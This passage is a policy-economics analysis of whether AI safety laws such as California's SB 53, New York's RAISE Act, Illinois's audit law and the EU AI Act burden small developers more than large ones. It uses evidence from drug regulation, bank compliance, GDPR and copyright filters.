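AI, like cement, has few firms, but a cement company pays to enter a market once and can then run its plant for decades. An established AI developer has to test each new model, so it keeps paying much of what a newcomer pays. Work that a developer does only once, such as writing the code for a filter, is closer to the cost of entering the cement market. Ryan also assumed that demand for cement would not grow, whereas demand for AI is growing quickly, which may attract newcomers even if entry becomes more expensive.

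### New drugs

Drug companies have a per-release cost much like an AI developer's pre-release testing, because they must show that each new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) studied how Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules affected firms with different research budgets. Drug research might have become less productive even without the rules, so Thomas used productivity trends in the United Kingdom as a comparison.

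The rules caused what Thomas calls "devastating" losses in research productivity at smaller US firms, but only moderate losses at the largest. The largest firms apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than enough to offset the lost productivity.

The earlier market model shows how a firm can pay for a rule and still gain from it. Suppose a large firm sells in 50 markets and faces a different small firm in each. Every firm earns 4 per market, so the large one earns 200. A new rule costs each firm 5, however much it sells. The small firms would lose money, so they leave. The large firm has every market to itself and earns 9 in each, or 445 in total after paying for the rule. Real gains would be much smaller, since a rule rarely drives out every small rival.

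The FDA can keep an untested drug off the market, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much testing is enough. A small developer that can't afford thorough testing may therefore release its model anyway, which would reduce safety rather than the number of competitors. An AI developer also has less time to recover the cost of each round of testing. A patent can protect a drug for years, but models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. But testing a model currently costs far less than clinical trials for a drug.

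### Banks

The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely, compares compliance costs at 469 US banks with up to $10 billion in assets. The banks reported what they spent in 2014 on staff, data processing, accounting, consultants and lawyers to comply with regulations. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800, or 8.7% of their expenses other than interest. Those with $1–10 billion spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9%.

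These averages allow a rough split into fixed and per-unit costs if each dollar of a bank's expenses counts as one unit. They imply total expenses, excluding interest, of about $1.9 million at the small banks and $62 million at the large ones. The formula F + vq then fits both groups if the fixed cost F is about $113,000 a year and the per-unit cost v is 2.7 cents per dollar of expenses.

| | Small bank | Large bank |
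|---|---|---|
| Expenses other than interest | $1.9 million | $62 million |
| Fixed compliance cost | $113,000 (6.0%) | $113,000 (0.2%) |
| Compliance cost that grows with the bank | $51,000 (2.7%) | $1.69 million (2.7%) |
| Total compliance cost | $164,000 (8.7%) | $1.8 million (2.9%) |

On these figures, the fixed part makes up over two-thirds of the small bank's compliance cost but only 6% of the large bank's. Further growth would barely reduce the share of the large bank's expenses that goes to compliance, which would still be about 2.7% if the bank grew tenfold. This is only an illustration, because a straight line will fit any two points.

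Dahl, Meyer and Neely found no evidence that larger banks did worse in supervisors' confidential ratings of bank management, which include how well each bank complies with the law. Weaker compliance could otherwise have explained why the larger banks spent less. But the costs are the banks' own estimates, and small banks may exaggerate theirs in the hope of getting lighter rules.

Later surveys found the same pattern, although the gap varied. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* covers more than 1,000 banks from 2014 to 2016. Compliance made up nearly 10% of expenses at the smallest banks and just over 5% at the largest, a twofold gap instead of a threefold one. *Too Small to Scale*, by Siems and Ross, compares the smallest and largest quarters of community banks using surveys from 2015 to 2024. The table gives the range across the ten years.

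| Share of each budget spent on compliance | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11–15.5% | 6–10% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22% | 10–14% |
| Consultants | 50–64% | 19–30% |
| Lawyers | 17–31% | 14–21% |

The gap for lawyers was not consistently significant, perhaps because a bank with more customers has more disputes. Siems and Ross conclude that compliance is more like a fixed overhead than a variable cost. They work for the association of state bank regulators and want lighter rules for small banks.

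Staff accounted for more than 60% of compliance spending in the 2014 survey, so the bank figures are a better guide to the cost of an AI developer's testing team than to the cost of its filters, which mostly use computing power. AI developers also vary much more in size than banks do. The large banks in the first table had about 33 times the expenses of the small ones, while Anthropic's revenue is over a thousand times that of a start-up with sales of $50 million a year. Bank examiners check that even the smallest banks comply, but nobody does the same for most AI developers.

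### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It covers companies in the EU and foreign companies that sell to people there, and it imposes both fixed and per-unit costs. Hiring a data protection officer is a fixed cost for many firms, while answering people's requests to see, correct or delete their data costs more if a firm holds more data.

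In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) estimated the GDPR's per-unit costs. They used a cloud provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only within the EU with similar American firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing. Demirer and colleagues calculated from the change in the firms' mix of data and computing that the rules had made each unit of data 22% more expensive on average.

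The per-unit cost itself rose 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14% for the largest fifth, possibly because large firms had better staff and systems for complying. The estimates for individual firms are noisy, and about 15% are negative. They may also partly reflect penalties that firms feared but never paid.

Even a 22% increase in the cost of data had little effect on firms' total costs, because data is a small part of those costs. Software firms had the largest increase. Their data became 28% more expensive, which raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3%. Data and computing make up about 12% of a software firm's costs, so its total costs rose by about 0.6%. Total costs rose by 0.16% for service firms and 0.08% for manufacturers. These figures exclude fixed compliance costs. A similar increase in the cost of inference would raise an AI developer's total costs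 far more, because inference is a large part of them.

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked at profits instead. They studied about 277,000 companies with patents outside the EU and compared industries that sold a lot to European consumers with industries that sold little, before and after 2018. They found no significant effect on profits across all the companies. At technology companies with more exposure to European consumers, profits fell by 2.1%, but sales did not fall. (An earlier version of the study, summarised by Citi, put the fall at 8% for companies in general.)

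Most of the cost seems to have been fixed. One-off expenses rose by about 23% and staff costs by about 11%, while operating expenses hardly changed. The effect on profits faded within about a year. The result for operating expenses is compatible with the findings of Demirer and colleagues, because Frey and Presidente could not have reliably detected a rise of 0.6%.

Differences by size were about as large as the average effect. When Frey and Presidente measured size by number of employees, small firms' profits fell by about two percentage points more than large firms' did. When they used total assets, only small firms had a significant loss, and when they used sales, there was no difference. They urge caution because their database contains few small firms. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, also found that small and medium-sized firms did worst. Profit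 margins at European companies that use a lot of data grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at similar American ones. Small firms can therefore have serious losses even when the average effect is close to zero.

The GDPR also changed whom companies bought from. Most websites use outside firms, or vendors, for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors of more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Frey and Presidente describe these effects as short-lived.

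A small vendor could have lost business this way even if it complied cheaply and well. Something similar could happen in AI. A business that worries about being liable for a chatbot's mistakes may choose a well-known developer because it can't easily judge how safe a small developer's model is.

Of all these rules, the GDPR is probably the most relevant to AI, because it applies to software companies around the world and imposes both fixed and per-unit costs. But violations can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 million in revenue could in theory be fined twice that amount. Small AI developers have much less reason to spend money on a voluntary commitment, so the GDPR's effects on small firms may overstate what voluntary AI rules would cost them.

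### Why mid-sized firms can have the heaviest burden

Among US firms, the share of the wage bill spent on compliance work rose with size up to about 500 employees, then fell. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, estimates this share from data on workers' occupations and tasks. The average was 1.34% between 2002 and 2014.

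This pattern can arise partly because many American rules exempt small employers. For example, the Family and Medical Leave Act generally applies to private companies only once they have 50 employees. A growing firm therefore becomes subject to more rules, each with its own paperwork and specialists. Beyond a certain size, few new rules apply, and the firm can spread the cost of the existing ones over more employees.

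Suppose basic compliance costs $500 per employee a year, and additional rules cost each firm with at least 250 employees another $1 million a year. The annual cost per employee is then $500 at a firm with 100 employees, $4,500 at a firm with 250, and $600 at a firm with 10,000.

Small banks don't fit this pattern, probably because many banking rules apply to banks of every size. The method may also miss some of what small firms spend, because it counts employees' wages but not payments to outside consultants. In the bank surveys, small and large banks differed most in their spending on consultants.

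For AI, this suggests that a rule may be hardest on developers that have just become large enough for it to apply. They would have the same new fixed costs as the leading developers but far less revenue. But a developer can grow much faster than an ordinary employer, so it might spend only a few months at that size.

### Copyright filters

YouTube's copyright filter, Content ID, compares each uploaded video with reference files supplied by music labels, film studios and other rights holders. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on the system, including staff and computing power. That $100 million was less than 1% of YouTube's advertising revenue that year, which was about $11 billion, but it would be ten years' revenue for a video site that brings in $10 million a year.

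Smaller platforms can license a filter from a specialist such as Audible Magic. The platform avoids most of the fixed cost but may pay a fee for everything it checks, as with AI safety filters bought from a vendor. These fees can be a problem for a site with many uploads and few viewers, because it pays for every upload but earns money only when someone watches. An AI developer with many free users has the same problem if it pays for each message.

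YouTube also earns money from its filter. When Content ID finds a match, most rights holders choose to leave the video up and collect advertising revenue from it, and YouTube keeps a share. A platform that licenses only the matching software would have to negotiate similar deals itself. AI developers have no obvious equivalent, since nobody would pay them to allow a dangerous answer.

A licensed filter probably works better for copyright than for AI safety. A song is much the same on every platform, so one supplier's library of reference files can serve them all, but people who want dangerous help from an AI model can keep rewording their requests to get past a filter.

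YouTube built Content ID even though US law did not generally require platforms to screen uploads, so a large company may pay for an expensive filter voluntarily. But YouTube was under pressure from rights holders, who knew which works they owned and could sue. People don't know in advance whether they would be victims of a biological attack, so they can't put the same pressure on an AI developer.

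## Do size thresholds in AI law spare small developers?

Safety frameworks, reports on new models and yearly audits are mostly fixed costs, so a law that required them of everyone would burden the smallest firms most, as banking rules do. Lawmakers therefore tend to exempt developers below a certain size or give them fewer duties. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's law covers the largest developers and the riskiest models and avoids burdening smaller companies.

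### Where the lines are

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, about 320 times as many as GPT-3 took. A company that trains one is a *frontier developer*, and it is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

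SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They also may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The fines, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that skips its report faces no fine under the law.

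The computing threshold already excludes most small companies. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed does about 1.4 × 10^18 calculations an hour, so 10^26 calculations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, that costs about $280 million, though newer chips are cheaper for the same work. The revenue threshold therefore benefits only developers that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars but don't yet sell much.

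New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. It also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's answers, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

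The amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At the prices above, training even one frontier model costs more than $100 million, so the new test mainly helped well-funded developers with low revenue. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

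Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, also with a $500 million threshold. It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. Their providers must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Training such a model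 costs at least about $28 million on the same assumptions, a tenth of the California figure. The number of models above the threshold has more than doubled since the first compliance guidance, according to Epoch AI data cited by Tech Jacks Solutions.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Before then, small and medium-sized firms had some relief but lost it as soon as they outgrew that category (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

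The Omnibus extended the relief to "small mid-caps", which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) defines as companies with under 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. These companies get simpler documentation, lighter quality-management rules and lower penalties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the relief concerns "high-risk" products, such as software for screening job applicants. A start-up that trains a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations still has the systemic-risk duties.

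No US federal law overrides the state laws, although several proposals would. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The draft used the same $500 million threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Mollenkamp reported that President Trump had signed an order days earlier setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

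Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as state laws the bill is meant to displace. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC was still arguing in late November that no president or agency could erase state AI laws.

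### Which duties are fixed costs?

Almost every duty in these laws imposes some kind of fixed cost. The table shows what makes a developer pay each cost again.

| Duty | Who has it | The developer pays again for each |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | large developers, California | year, when it reviews the framework |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | large developers, California | quarter |
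| Basic report on a new model | all frontier developers, California | release |
| Summary of risk assessments and outside evaluators' role | large developers, California | release |
| Incident report | all frontier developers, California | incident |
| Share of the regulator's costs | large developers, New York from 2027 | billing period |
| Independent audit | large developers, Illinois from 2028 | year |
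| Documentation and training-data summary | most general-purpose providers, EU | release |
| Testing and risk reduction | providers above 10^25, EU | release, plus upkeep |

The number of incident reports could in principle grow as a developer's models are used more, but California defines incidents narrowly. The definition covers catastrophes, deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and cases where a model deceives its developer in dangerous ways, so a developer should rarely have to file a report.

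How much New York's fee burdens the smaller developers it covers depends on how the regulator divides it. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large developers pay "pro rata shares" of what the regulator spends on administering the act. If the regulator divides a $10 million cost equally among five developers, each pays $2 million, which is 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year. If it divides the cost in proportion to revenue, every developer pays the same percentage of its revenue.

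None of the three state laws directly requires a runtime classifier or any other safeguard that runs on every use. But California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that promises in its framework to filter every exchange is legally bound to keep paying for the filter. A rival that promised less can comply at a lower cost per unit. The law therefore makes fixed costs more alike among large developers but does little to equalise per-unit costs, which do the most harm to a firm that bears them alone.

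### What might compliance cost?

The best-known official estimate, from a 2021 study for the European Commission, put compliance at €29,277 a year for an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. Wu and Liu think this is far too low, because compliance at their own company, PerceptIn, cost 2.3 times as much as research and development. They add that companies rarely have to disclose compliance costs separately, so outside analysts tend to miss some of them.

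PerceptIn's figure is broad, however, and includes $300,000 a year for a test site in China and $500,000 for marketing and preparation in Japan to win officials' confidence. Cars on public roads also face checks that a chatbot doesn't, and the Commission's study came before the EU had drafted its rules for general-purpose models, so we can't learn much about frontier models from either estimate.

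Still, the estimates give a sense of scale. The table compares them and the blogger's guess of $25 million for a broad testing programme with the revenue of three firms. The first is the start-up in Wu and Liu's simulation, the second has just crossed the $500 million threshold, and the third earns what Anthropic would in a year at its third-quarter rate. For simplicity, the table treats one euro as one dollar.

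| Annual cost | $2 million in revenue | $501 million | $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29,277 (Commission study) | 1.5% | 0.006% | 0.00004% |
| $344,000 (one PerceptIn deployment) | 17% | 0.07% | 0.0005% |
| $25 million (broad testing programme) | 1,250% | 5% | 0.04% |

The first two costs would be small for a firm just above the threshold. The testing programme would be a heavy expense, but SB 53 doesn't require one of any particular size. The law's duties are affordable partly because they are light. A large developer has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and then do what it said. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough," and argues that the state has no systematic way to check even whether developers follow through.

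Fines with a fixed maximum are also a smaller burden for bigger firms. California's $1 million maximum is about 17 hours of revenue for a firm that takes in $501 million a year, but less than eight minutes for one that takes in $68 billion.

### Do large developers want these rules to hurt rivals?

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in their 1983 paper *Raising Rivals' Costs*. When competitors' costs rise, they produce less and the price goes up. The company gains overall if it earns more from the higher price than it pays in extra costs.

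In the earlier market, two firms each earn 4. If a new rule adds 0.1 per unit to one firm's costs and 0.6 to the other's, the first firm's profit rises to 4.55 and the second's falls to 2.67. In this market, the first firm gains whenever the rule adds more than twice as much per unit to its rival's costs as to its own. A fixed cost doesn't affect the price in this way, so it helps the large firm only if it drives a rival out or keeps a new one from entering, as seems to have happened with cement.

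In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using this kind of tactic. He wrote that it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state rules that he said was damaging start-ups. (Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself.) Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. Amodei replied that the company had supported exempting developers with under $500 million in revenue, that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that hurting them would make no sense.

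The thresholds mostly support Amodei's claim about start-ups. A developer below the computing threshold has no duties under SB 53, and one above it with low revenue has only the basic ones. For the exempt firms, the result is the opposite of what the theory predicts, because Anthropic pays for the framework and they don't.

The theory fits competition among the large developers better. The California legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring one adds little to their costs. It adds more for a large rival that has done little safety work, such as xAI. Compliance also takes a larger share of revenue from a developer that has just crossed the size threshold. Anthropic could therefore benefit from SB 53 without harming any start-ups. But the law is also meant to make careless rivals do the same work, so we can't infer Anthropic's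 motive from the benefit.

The lobbying record is mixed. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the tech industry, which would be odd if the industry saw the law as a way to hold back newcomers. OpenAI backed the Illinois law while trade groups opposed it, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

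The same split appeared in September 2026, when California passed two laws on AI auditors. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared they would add to a patchwork of standards.

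Anthropic also faces political risk for supporting regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors its positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It expects to continue its advocacy anyway. That suggests it isn't just seeking an easy commercial advantage, although a company might accept political risk for a large enough advantage.

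### Would a firm stay below the line?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a worry that developers will train models with just under 10^26 calculations, or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million.

A developer rarely gains by holding down its revenue to stay under the $500 million threshold. Suppose crossing the threshold adds $5 million a year in costs, and the firm keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns. It then needs $25 million in extra revenue to break even, so it would make less profit with revenue between $500 million and $525 million than at $500 million. A developer that doubles its revenue every year would pass this range within a year. Splitting the company wouldn't keep it under the threshold, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates.

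The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing developer can pass the threshold before it counts as large. A developer with $400 million in revenue in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

Staying under the computing threshold is more tempting. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 calculations is probably almost as good as one trained with 10^26, and its developer has no duties under SB 53, even if it belongs to a company with $50 billion in revenue. This could suit only a developer that isn't competing for first place.

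### What do the thresholds miss?

Revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford, because investors can fund an AI company for years before it has much to sell. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) therefore also counts spending. Its "large" tier covers frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Developers in this tier would need a framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside body to assess their safeguards continuously.

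The table applies the tests to five invented developers, all of which offer their models in Europe. The revenue and spending figures are totals for the past three years.

| Developer | Large under SB 53? | Covered by the original RAISE Act? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | EU systemic-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, no revenue, $2 billion spent | no | yes | no | yes |
| Frontier model, $600 million in revenue ($300 million last year), $1.5 billion spent | no | yes | yes | yes |
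| Frontier model, $60 billion in revenue, $30 billion spent | yes | yes | yes (very large) | yes |
| Model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations, $20 million in revenue | no | no | no | yes |
| Small team that lightly retrains a downloaded frontier model | no | no | no | probably not |

The first developer could easily pay for a framework, and its model might be as dangerous as the third's, but neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would require it to write one. EU law covers the fourth, which may struggle to afford the work.

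The last row may be the most worrying. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has itself used or intends to use. A team that downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals uses very little, so it appears to fall outside the law even if the resulting model is dangerous. As training becomes more efficient, a small team may also be able to build a dangerous model from scratch with fewer than 10^26 operations.

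The California legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that new laws might then be necessary. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), published two months before that deadline, lists the choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't use that power to cover a small developer with a dangerous model.

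Laws could instead regulate models by what they can do. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a 2025 report commissioned by the governor favours this approach, under which a small model that helps design malware would get scrutiny, while a larger one used only for business analytics might not. The EU already does this in part, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

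But a developer knows its computing budget before training, and it doesn't know what the model can do until someone tests it. Testing is one of the fixed costs that the exemptions are meant to spare small developers. A rule based on capabilities would have to either make every developer pay for at least a basic test, such as the $50,000 of runs and one specialist in the earlier hacking example, or have a public body do the testing for free.
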